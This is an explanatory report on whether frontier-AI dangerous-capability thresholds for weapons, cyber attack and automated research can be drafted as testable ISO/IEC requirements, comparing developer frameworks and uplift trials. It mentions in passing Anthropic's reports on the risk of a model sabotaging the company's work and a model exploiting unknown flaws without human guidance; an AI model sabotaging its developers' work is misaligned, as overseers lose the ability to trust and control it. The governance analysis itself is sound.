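# Can dangerous-capability thresholds for AI be written as verifiable requirements in a standard?

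## What must a "shall" clause satisfy, and what is a capability threshold?

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which its developer commits to applying stronger safeguards. Several large developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, publish these thresholds in policies called safety frameworks. The abilities include helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer networks and automating AI research. Usually, the developer writes the framework, judges whether its model has crossed a threshold, and can amend the framework later. Regulators, insurers and customers who want to rely on a threshold therefore have reason to want common requirements that someone other than the developer can verify.

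Technical standards are the usual form for such a text. A standard for electrical plugs lets a buyer in one country trust a product from another, because both sides can test the plug against the same words. Two bodies write many of the standards used worldwide: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has 167 national standards bodies as members (ISO/IEC, 2026), and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. Their committees share drafting rules, whose examples include screws, connectors and iron ore, and a threshold for AI models would have to meet the same rules.

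### "Shall", "should" and "may"

ISO/IEC (2021) set out these rules in Part 2 of their Directives, the manual for everyone who drafts an ISO or IEC standard. The ninth edition, of May 2021, is still in force in October 2026. A new edition of Part 1, which governs committees, votes and deadlines, took effect on 5 October, but it still cites the 2021 edition of Part 2. Rossi (2026) told ISO's members about the new Part 1 in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* and announced no new Part 2. The clauses that matter most here, the definition of a requirement and the rule on verifiability, were the same in the eighth edition of 2018.

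"Shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define in clause 3.3.3 as an expression that conveys "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled" and from which nobody may deviate and still claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee thinks particularly suitable without ruling out others (3.3.4), so a company can ignore every "should" in a standard and still claim to conform to it. "May" gives permission (3.3.5). Clause 7.1 requires that readers be able to tell these apart, so drafters may not substitute other verbs. They may not use "must" for a requirement of their own, because ISO and IEC reserve that word for constraints from outside the standard, such as a national law or a law of nature (7.6).

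The verb "can" expresses possibility or capability (7.5), and a capability, in the sense of clause 3.3.7, is the ability needed to do or achieve a specified thing. The sentence "this model can help a novice to make a weapon" is therefore a statement of capability, which may be true or false but does not require anyone to do anything. To turn it into a requirement, a drafter has to specify who shall do what, and how to check that they did it.

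Even then, a standard is binding only when a law or a contract refers to it (clause 4). The same clause bars committees from writing legal or statutory requirements into the text. The committee supplies wording that an assessor can apply, and a legislator or a contracting party decides who has to follow it.

### The rule on verifiability

Clause 5.5 is short. Requirements shall be objectively verifiable, and a committee may include only those that somebody can verify. ISO and IEC give two phrases that drafters shall not use, "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength", on the ground that they are subjective. The difference is easiest to see in an ordinary pair of clauses, for which the figures are invented:

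- *Vague:* The table shall be sufficiently strong.
- *Testable:* When a load of 100 kg rests for 10 minutes on a disc 200 mm in diameter at the centre of the table top, the top shall not sag by more than 2 mm.

Two honest inspectors can disagree about the vague clause, since one may think the table must hold dishes and the other that it must hold a person. The testable clause leaves little room for disagreement because it specifies a load, a method of applying it and a limit. An inspector who has never met the drafters can follow it. Clause 4 requires the text to be comprehensible to qualified people who took no part in preparing it.

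The clause is verifiable whether or not 100 kg is the right load. Someone on the committee had to judge how people use tables and how much breakage is tolerable, and no measurement could have made that choice for them. Debates on AI thresholds often mix the complaint that a limit is arbitrary with the complaint that nobody can measure it, but only the second is an objection under clause 5.5.

The clause has two further provisions that matter more for AI than for furniture. A committee shall not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test method can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee does not count as a substitute for such a test. By analogy, a developer's assurance that its model is safe would not replace a missing test.

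### Performance before design

Besides using testable words, a drafter has to decide what to test. Under Clause 5.4 of the Directives, requirements should concern performance wherever possible and leave the design open. The Directives use a table as an example. "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement. It is easy to check, but it rules out a good table with three steel legs. A performance requirement describes the stability and strength the table has to show under test, however it is made.

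A limit on an AI model's size, or on the computing power used to train it, is a design requirement. It is simple to verify, but it is only loosely tied to what the model can do and is likely to become outdated as methods improve. A limit on what the model achieves in a test would be a performance requirement, the kind ISO and IEC prefer. However, they warn that performance requirements can lead to complicated, costly and lengthy testing, and that a drafter who relies on them may leave out a feature that matters. For example, a standard that only sets load tests for a table would allow a top that gives off poisonous fumes.

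Under the same clause, committees are, as a rule, to omit requirements on the manufacturing process in favour of tests on the finished product. However, some goods need a reference to the process, such as hot rolling, and pressure vessels can even need an inspection of the manufacturing process. The Directives do not explain in general when the exception applies. A plausible reading is that it covers cases where a test on the finished product would miss the fault or come too late. This reading will matter for AI models.

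### What a test method has to state

Unless a standard specifies the test, "the developer shall test the model" is no more useful than "the table shall be strong". Clause 18 gives the order in which a committee may set out a test method: the principle, the materials and apparatus, the preparation of samples, the procedure, the expression of results and the test report. The expression of results includes the method of calculation, the precision of the test and, in ISO standards, the measurement uncertainty. The test report has to identify the sample, the standard and method used, the results, any deviation from the procedure, anything unusual the tester observed, and the date.

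Each item has a counterpart in the testing of AI models. The sample is a particular version of the model, with or without its safety training. The apparatus includes the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The procedure includes elicitation, which is the prompting, computing budget and extra training that testers use to try to bring out the model's full ability. If the standard leaves any of these open, two laboratories may both follow it and measure different things. ISO and IEC address this problem for ordinary equipment. If only one manufacturer makes an apparatus and others cannot readily obtain it, the standard has to specify the apparatus closely enough for all parties to run comparable tests (18.5.4). If several methods are adequate, the committee should in principle choose one; if it allows more, it may name a referee method to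 resolve disputes (18.5.5).

A measurement must be accurate enough to check the limit. Clause 18.5.6 requires a method that determines unambiguously whether the sample meets the requirement. If the gauge under the table reads 1.9 mm with an uncertainty of ±0.2 mm, the true sag may be anywhere from 1.7 mm to 2.1 mm, and the limit is 2 mm. The inspector therefore needs a decision rule, a stated way of turning an uncertain measurement into pass or fail. One rule accepts any reading up to 2 mm. A stricter one accepts only readings up to 1.8 mm, so that doubtful readings count against the maker. Both rules are verifiable, but they give opposite verdicts on this table. This is a minor matter for a gauge, but if an AI test's uncertainty were as wide as the gap between a safe and a dangerous model, the decision rule would largely determine the verdict.

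Two other provisions limit what a committee can do with a test. Describing a test method in a standard does not oblige anyone to use it (18.5.1); the obligation has to come from a separate requirement, a regulation or a contract. Any document that a standard incorporates as binding must also be publicly available, either free or on fair commercial terms (10.2), which is a problem if the test questions have to stay secret.

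### Four things a clause can bind

The provisions above allow four kinds of clause, which differ in what the assessor examines, although the Directives do not themselves classify requirements this way.

| What the clause binds | A clause for a table | A clause for an AI model | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result | The top shall not sag by more than 2 mm under the stated load. | The model shall score below a stated limit on a stated test. | The measured value |
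| A test procedure | The maker shall carry out the load test and report the sag. | The developer shall run the stated test, with the stated tools and number of attempts, and report the score. | The test report |
| An organisation's process | The maker shall inspect each delivery of timber and keep a record. | The developer shall assess each model before release and record who took the decision. | Records, and how staff work |
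| A documented argument | The maker shall set out, with evidence, why the table is safe in a school. | The developer shall set out, with evidence, why the model is below the threshold. | The document, against a list of required contents |

Of the four clauses, the result clause is the only one where a buyer learns something directly about the table from a pass. A maker can satisfy the procedure clause with a table that sags by 30 mm, as long as the maker reports the figure honestly. Process clauses are common and well accepted in standards. Management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, consist largely of duties on an organisation. But an organisation can follow its process exactly and still make a bad decision.

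The documented argument is the hardest of the four to classify. ISO/IEC allow a standard to require documentation with a product, and the committee must specify the content of that documentation where relevant (19.4.3). An assessor can verify that the document exists, covers each prescribed heading and cites real evidence. But a clause saying the argument "shall be convincing" has the same defect as "sufficiently strong", and a drafter would need criteria for a good argument that two assessors apply in the same way.

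A standard probably cannot let each developer choose and declare its own limit on help with weapons. Clause 5.9 accepts something similar for complex products, where the supplier states the values and the standard fixes how to measure and state them. But this approach is not acceptable for health and safety requirements, and a limit on help with weapons seems to be one.

Conformity assessment means checking that a product or an organisation meets the requirements. The maker can do it and issue its own declaration, a customer can do it before buying, or an independent body can do it and issue a certificate. The requirement should read the same in all three cases. The committees that write standards do not issue certificates, and ISO and IEC forbid them to specify marks of conformity in a product standard, since such marks normally belong to the rules of a certification system (19.4.1). An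 independent assessor makes a verdict more credible, but if a clause is as vague as "sufficiently strong", the assessor can only offer another opinion.

Publishing a Technical Specification instead of an International Standard would not avoid clause 5.5. ISO and IEC use Technical Specifications for subjects still under technical development, and these may contain requirements, but the same drafting rules apply. Technical Reports are exempt only because they may not contain requirements at all (3.1.8). For immature technologies, ISO/IEC provide a preliminary stage with no target publication dates, although Rossi warned committees that such items now lapse after 24 months without progress. A full project has 36 months to reach approval, with one possible extension of up to a year for an International Standard. Time spent comparing results between laboratories does not count towards that limit,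 which helps any committee that wants to check whether an AI test gives consistent results.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model should have stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The two are easy to confuse because developers adopt capability thresholds out of concern about risk, but models with the same abilities can pose different risks. For example, a model that anyone can freely download and alter almost certainly poses more risk than an identical copy available only to vetted customers behind filters, because risk also depends on who has access, what those people want, and how well the rest of society can defend itself.

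A risk threshold can be stated as a number, which is an advantage in a standard. An illustrative threshold, again, would be less than one chance in 100,000 per year that the model contributes to an event with a thousand deaths. But no tester can observe such a frequency in a new model, so it has to be estimated from a chain of assumptions about attackers, their skills and the obstacles in their way. The product lifetime in clause 5.5 has a similar problem, because a precise figure is no help without a test that can verify it in reasonable time. Capability is nearer to something a laboratory can measure, and a test score can serve as an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for the capability or the risk. How well it does so has to be established empirically, and may differ for weapons, cyber attack and automated research.

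Safety frameworks link capability thresholds to safeguards through if-then rules. If a model reaches a given capability, the developer must put certain protections in place before going further, for example before releasing the model. A model that crosses the threshold can therefore still conform, provided the safeguards are in place.

The drafter therefore needs criteria for both halves of the clause. The "shall" belongs in the second half, which states what the developer must do, but an assessor who cannot verify the first half does not know whether that duty has arisen. The clause "If the model gives serious help to a weapon-maker, the developer shall apply stronger safeguards" is grammatically correct, but both "serious" and "stronger" are open to the same objection as "sufficiently strong".

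A load test can show that a table is strong enough, but a model's failure at a dangerous task shows only that it failed under those conditions, with those prompts and that number of attempts. A more skilful tester, or an attacker with more time, might have succeeded. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model has the ability. A low score, which a developer needs in order to avoid the safeguards, is evidence that the model lacks the ability only to the extent that the testers tried hard enough.

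A drafter could write a clause that sets both a test and a limit, prescribes only the test, regulates how the developer reaches its decision, or requires a written argument that the model is below the threshold. Clauses further from the measured result are easier to write in verifiable terms, but passing them shows less about the danger. Which of these four kinds of clause can express a capability threshold?

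## What do published thresholds say, and which of their words can be tested?

Developers have already written many of the thresholds that a standards committee would have to turn into clauses. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve published safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research.

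OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover all three subjects between them, in quite different words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year. OpenAI promised to develop the framework further in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, but was still applying the 2025 thresholds two weeks later. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. METR reproduces version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) still worked from that version in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* in July 2026.

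### The parts of a threshold

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its High capability level, and during development as well for models at its Critical level. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond the help they would have had anyway, and OpenAI assumes they would have had unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

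An assessor would have to check up to five things in such a sentence: who the model helps, the baseline, how much the model helps, the task, and the resulting harm. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Its sentence doesn't state the harm, but a footnote to the framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

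The table splits eight thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks in the same way. "Definition" marks a phrase that two readers could apply to most cases and get the same result. "Example" marks a phrase that the developer explains only with examples, and "adjective" marks a word of degree without a defined scale.

| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Size of the help | Task | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
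| OpenAI, weapons, High | Definition: basic relevant technical background | Definition: tools of 2021 | Adjective: "meaningful" | Create a "known" threat; no list | In a footnote |
| OpenAI, weapons, Critical | "Expert", or nobody | Absent | "Enable"; no amount | Example: a new agent as dangerous as the worst known class; or full synthesis without people | In a footnote |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Example: undergraduate science degree | Absent | Adjective: "significantly" | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Adjective: "catastrophic" |
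| Anthropic, novel weapons | Example: millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Example: best AI models of 2023 | Definition: replaces a world-leading specialist | Definition: every step from design to dissemination | Example: comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Adjective: "low to medium resourced" | Definition: no generative AI | "Uplift"; no amount | "Reference scenarios" | Adjective: "severe scale" |
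| OpenAI, cyber, High | Absent | "Existing" bottlenecks; no date | "Removes" bottlenecks | Adjective: "reasonably hardened" targets | In a footnote |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody: the model acts alone | Absent | Does not apply | Adjectives: "many", "hardened" | In a footnote |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Absent | Definition: no generative AI | Adjective: "sufficient" | Adjective: "high impact" attacks | Adjective: "severe scale" |

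None of the eight thresholds specifies a set of tasks, a score or a number of attempts, so an assessor would have no test procedure to follow even if every term were defined.

The description of the actor is the easiest part of a threshold to fix. Companies currently label the same person differently. A science graduate is close to OpenAI's "novice", but Microsoft, whose framework METR also reproduces, gives an education in science or engineering as its example of a medium-skilled actor. A committee could resolve this by specifying a degree, a number of years in a laboratory and the skills the person lacks.

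Specifying a baseline takes little more than a date and a list of tools, but the choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons includes the best AI models of 2023, which could already explain some laboratory work. A new model therefore adds less to that baseline than to OpenAI's, which is the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons has no baseline. If an assessor used whatever is on the market as the baseline, a dangerous model would stop counting as dangerous once a competitor sold an equally dangerous one.

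"Meaningful", "significantly" and "sufficient" are harder to replace. "Sufficient" is close to a phrase that ISO and IEC forbid. For each word, a drafter would need a quantity, such as the difference in success between people with the model and people without it. The drafter would then need a trial to measure that quantity, and then a limit.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows what better definitions can achieve. In Anthropic's 2025 policy, as reproduced by METR, the corresponding threshold was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states, for example through a "dramatic reduction in technical barriers". A reader could reasonably have decided that a model met this threshold if it only sped up such a programme's routine work. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 to track the intended threat better, according to its change log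 (Anthropic, 2026). The current version applies when a model would let a well-resourced team complete every step from designing an agent to spreading it, where the team would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist. In footnotes, Anthropic explains that "a small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds, and that the harm is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

This is much closer to a clause in a standard, because whether they would have needed the specialist is a factual question. But nobody can test it directly, since that would mean developing and releasing a weapon. An assessor would have to test harmless parts of the work and infer from the results how the whole would go. A drafter can therefore define every word of a threshold and still not meet clause 5.5 of the ISO/IEC Directives.

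In the cyber thresholds, most of the uncertainty is about the task. A standard could replace "many hardened real-world critical systems" with a number of systems from a stated list and specify which defences each system has. The word "including" is a bigger problem. OpenAI writes that a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, "including by" automating complete attacks or automating the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities. A model could therefore fail at both and still reach High in some other way, so a standard would need to list every way of reaching it.

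OpenAI's use of its Critical threshold in September 2026 shows how much room for interpretation such wording leaves. The framework's first route to that level is the ability to develop working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention". *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement that the model Astra had reached the level, states more plainly that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The announcement omits the severity levels and describes the systems as well-protected rather than critical. A person who stepped in once an hour would violate the framework's condition on human involvement but not the announcement's. The announcement is a summary for the public, and OpenAI may well have applied the full text, but an outside assessor would need to know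 which version decided the matter.

### Ability and harm

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the effect of that capability, which is enough help with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, but note that a model can meet the first without yet meeting the second.

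Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each type of attack as the number of attempts per year times the chance of success times the damage per success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, that 2% succeed and that each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A new model then automates the attack from start to finish, attempts rise to 1,500 and the success rate rises to 3%. The expected harm is now $45 million a year, of which the model has added $25 million. Because the model automates complete attacks, it is at OpenAI's High level if the targets count as reasonably hardened. Whether it reaches Google DeepMind's threshold depends on what "severe scale" means. If that were a billion dollars, the model would be far below the threshold, and it might stay there for years if few criminals adopted it or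 defenders patched quickly.

Access to the model matters too. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model on open sale, lower for one that only approved customers can use, and potentially higher for one that anyone can download. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind would allow an adjustment for access. METR quotes the company's description of its thresholds as levels at which models may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". Restricted access is arguably such a measure, so two assessors could disagree on whether to count it.

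Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but the cyber one is closer to a risk threshold. Its advantage is that it would not require safeguards for a capable model that changes little in the world. OpenAI's wording may require them for such a model, but an assessor can at least try to check in a laboratory whether a model meets it.

Anthropic, the third company, has no cyber threshold to compare. Anterola and colleagues note that in the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic described the relevant abilities but wrote that the exact threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category, and version 3.4 has not restored it.

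### Thresholds on automated research

The thresholds on AI research contain the most numbers. OpenAI rates a model High if its effect, relative to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it causes improvements like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

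Anthropic's threshold can also be met in two ways. The first is if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is if AI progress reaches twice the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase. A footnote illustrates the doubled rate. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). At twice the rate, two years of progress happen in one, so the gain is 81-fold (9 × 9).

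Anthropic added the footnote because an earlier wording was ambiguous. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. According to Anthropic's change log, readers noticed that this could mean either progress in what models can do or the productivity of researchers. The two differ because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic stated that it meant progress in what models can do.

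Two readers may therefore measure different things even when a threshold includes a figure. Even in the repaired text, an assessor still has to interpret "plausible". The text also refers to a rate of progress that Anthropic may "observe or expect", so a forecast can meet that condition before anyone has measured anything.

### The tests behind the words

Developers do run tests, but they tie them only loosely to the thresholds. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if evaluations can measure abilities that closely correspond to the potential harm. Its automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", which are scores it sets in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a capability level. The questions on biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent.

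A fixed score on a fixed test would be close to a result clause, but OpenAI's procedure uses scores only as evidence for a judgment. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior employees, which may find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or request a deeper study with outside experts or laboratory work. The group's finding reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. A low score allows the group to find that a model is below the threshold but does not require it to.

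This is a sensible way to treat imperfect tests, but an outsider could not repeat the decision from the framework alone, because it doesn't include the indicative scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, likewise complains that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations and that readers have to look in the reports that accompany each model. Those reports are published after the company has chosen the tests, which is too late for a standard meant to give every developer the same ones.

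### From evaluations to arguments

Anthropic has gone further and stopped trying to name the tests in advance. On 10 February 2026, it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a written report for every clearly more capable model on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

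Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and applied similar thinking to the whole policy. In the current version, Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, a developer whose model has reached one should make "a strong argument" that the danger is under control. For non-novel weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the product or stealing the model.

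Three words in that text would be a problem for someone drafting a standard. "Should" makes the duty a recommendation. Anthropic intends this, and says it cannot commit to these industry-wide recommendations on its own. "Significantly" now appears in the duty instead of the threshold, but it is no easier to measure there. The Directives use "strong" in their own example of an unverifiable requirement, which describes a table.

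Anthropic acknowledges that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It favours having third parties decide which arguments are adequate, and it names standards-setting organisations among the bodies that might do so in the shorter term. If one did, its committee would still have to decide what makes an argument adequate.

OpenAI is moving in the same direction in how it trains models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The ideal is a safety case, an organised argument backed by evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI.

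### Should the wording stay loose?

The best reason for loose wording is that tests go out of date faster than the danger changes. A set of questions can become too easy within months, while "significant help to a weapon-maker" will mean much the same in five years. METR quotes a passage in which Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on similar grounds, saying that they give flexibility while the understanding of risk assessment is still developing.

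Anthropic tried the opposite approach in its first policy, of September 2023, which set fixed evaluation intervals, named tasks and a numerical safety margin. When Anthropic reviewed the first year, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy with others it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. One set of evaluations did not establish the required margin, a sixfold increase in scale, because nobody could confidently predict abilities that far ahead. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

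This problem would be worse for a formal standard than for a company policy. Anthropic amended its policy four times between February and July 2026, while an ISO project can take three years. A test the committee chose at the start could be useless by the time anyone had to pass it.

The same episode supports the reply, because the date in the policy let anyone with access to the records establish that an evaluation was three days late. If the policy had called for evaluations "at appropriate intervals", there would have been no lapse to report or correct. Flexible wording also benefits the party that applies it. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can adopt a weaker trigger while claiming to match its competitors, which puts pressure on them to follow.

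Outside studies confirm that there is little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A company that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could be less vague without any advance in the science.

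The scores warrant some caution. The criteria follow a risk management model that Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, had helped develop. The scoring involved judgement and measured the presence of commitments more than their quality. The study also covers far more than thresholds, and it predates Anthropic's rewrite. Its finding on wording is more reliable than the exact percentages because any reader can confirm it from the texts.

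Since that rewrite, Anthropic has published more about its reasoning, in Risk Reports that appear every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review does not cover the substance of its decisions.

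## Can uplift be measured precisely enough for a pass or fail limit?

"Meaningful" and "significantly", two of the vaguest words in the weapons thresholds, both describe uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with a stated baseline of other tools. This is a causal comparison between what people achieve with the model and what the same people would have achieved without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so researchers run a randomised controlled trial, as medicine does for new drugs. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups, or arms, give the model to only one, and compare success rates. If 10% succeed with the model and 5% without it, the uplift is 5 percentage points as a difference and 2 as a ratio.

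A drafter could turn this into a clause with a limit:

*The model shall not raise novices' success at task T above k times the baseline.*

In an if-then rule, the duty to apply stronger safeguards would begin at the same limit. The clause contains no adjectives, and the value of k is a policy choice, like the 100 kg on the table. It remains unclear whether an assessor can determine from a trial if a model is above or below k.

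A ratio works badly for very hard and very easy tasks. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, which is likely on a realistic weapons task, the ratio can't be calculated. If more than half of the control arm succeeds, the ratio cannot reach 2 even when everyone with the model succeeds. A difference in success rates avoids both problems but can hide a large change. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, but it means ten times as many people can do the task. A committee might have to set limits on both the ratio and the difference.

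### The largest laboratory trial

The best evidence on novices comes from a trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

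The main measure, which the team registered before the trial began, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with the models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably compatible with the models cutting success to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

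If k is 2, whether the models pass depends on the decision rule, as it did for the table that sagged by 1.9 mm. They pass if only the measured ratio of 0.79 has to be below 2, but not if the whole interval does.

Other results in the same trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the team fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper end is the same by coincidence). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but this analysis does not rule out a doubling either.

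The success rate for growing cells was 68.8% with the models and 55.3% without them. Because success cannot exceed 100%, the highest possible ratio at that baseline is 1.8, so any model, however good, would pass a clause with k at 2 on this task.

The definition of success also has to stay the same for the whole trial. On the second day, Hong and colleagues relaxed the condition for moving on from the opening task because so few people met it. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which arm, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because the supplied materials limited what participants could make. This is defensible in research, and the team disclosed it. In a conformity assessment, changing the pass mark after the samples are in could decide the verdict, so a committee would need pilot trials to set the mark before anyone relies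 on it.

### How many people a verdict needs

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each arm, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference, known as its power. Far fewer people succeeded than expected. At the internet arm's actual success rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% power to detect a tripling.

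A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each arm, n, to detect a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The trial would therefore need about 430 people in each arm, or 860 in all, which is more than five times the size of the largest trial so far. Every row below describes a doubling, but the number of people needed depends heavily on how hard the task is.

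| Success without the model | Success with the model | People in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

A committee could make trials cheaper by choosing an easier task, but an easier task would resemble the making of a weapon less.

A developer who claims conformity has to show that the ratio is *below* 2, which takes more people than detecting a doubling. If 5% succeed without the model and the model doesn't help at all, each arm needs about 620 people for the upper end of the 95% interval to fall below 2 in four trials out of five. If the model helps a little (a true ratio of 1.4), each arm needs about 2,000, because the true value is closer to the limit.

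If the standard instead let a developer pass whenever a trial found "no significant difference", the easiest way to pass would be to run a tiny trial. With ten people in each arm, the difference is statistically significant only if about five succeed with the model and none succeed without it. If the true success rates are 10% with the model and 5% without it, that happens in roughly one trial in a thousand, so the developer would almost always pass even though the model doubles the success rate.

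Counting partial progress would yield more information from each participant, as the analysis of the 22 steps did. But Hong and colleagues chose their pooled statistical model after the trial, from several candidates that broadly agreed on the overall effect but differed on individual tasks. A standard would have to name one method in advance. A pass would also rest on how far people got, which is weaker evidence about whether they could finish.

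Time may limit such trials more than money does. One of the people who ran the trial puts its cost at $1.9 million, comparable to that of some written test sets (METR, 2026). But the trial took four people over a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. An eight-week trial with a year of preparation would be hard to fit within any AI equivalent of the "reasonably short time" that clause 5.5 allows for lifetime tests.

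The same account proposes joint trials about twice a year, with faster written tests for each model in between. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap, although each extra arm needs its own participants to give precise results. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after release if a trial goes badly, which is impossible for a model that people have already downloaded.

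### Trials of written plans

Most other uplift trials assess only written plans. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had teams play attackers and compared those who had a language model with those who had only the internet. According to Anterola and colleagues, the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. The models of that time are now obsolete, and the study is useful mainly as an example of trial design. It had a control group, but it scored each plan as a whole, so it could not show which part of the work the model had made easier.

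Anthropic's early trials had a similar form. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using Anthropic's model Claude. For Claude Opus 4, in 2025, each group had eight to ten members, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). That comparison covered seven developers and listed no such trial for the other six.

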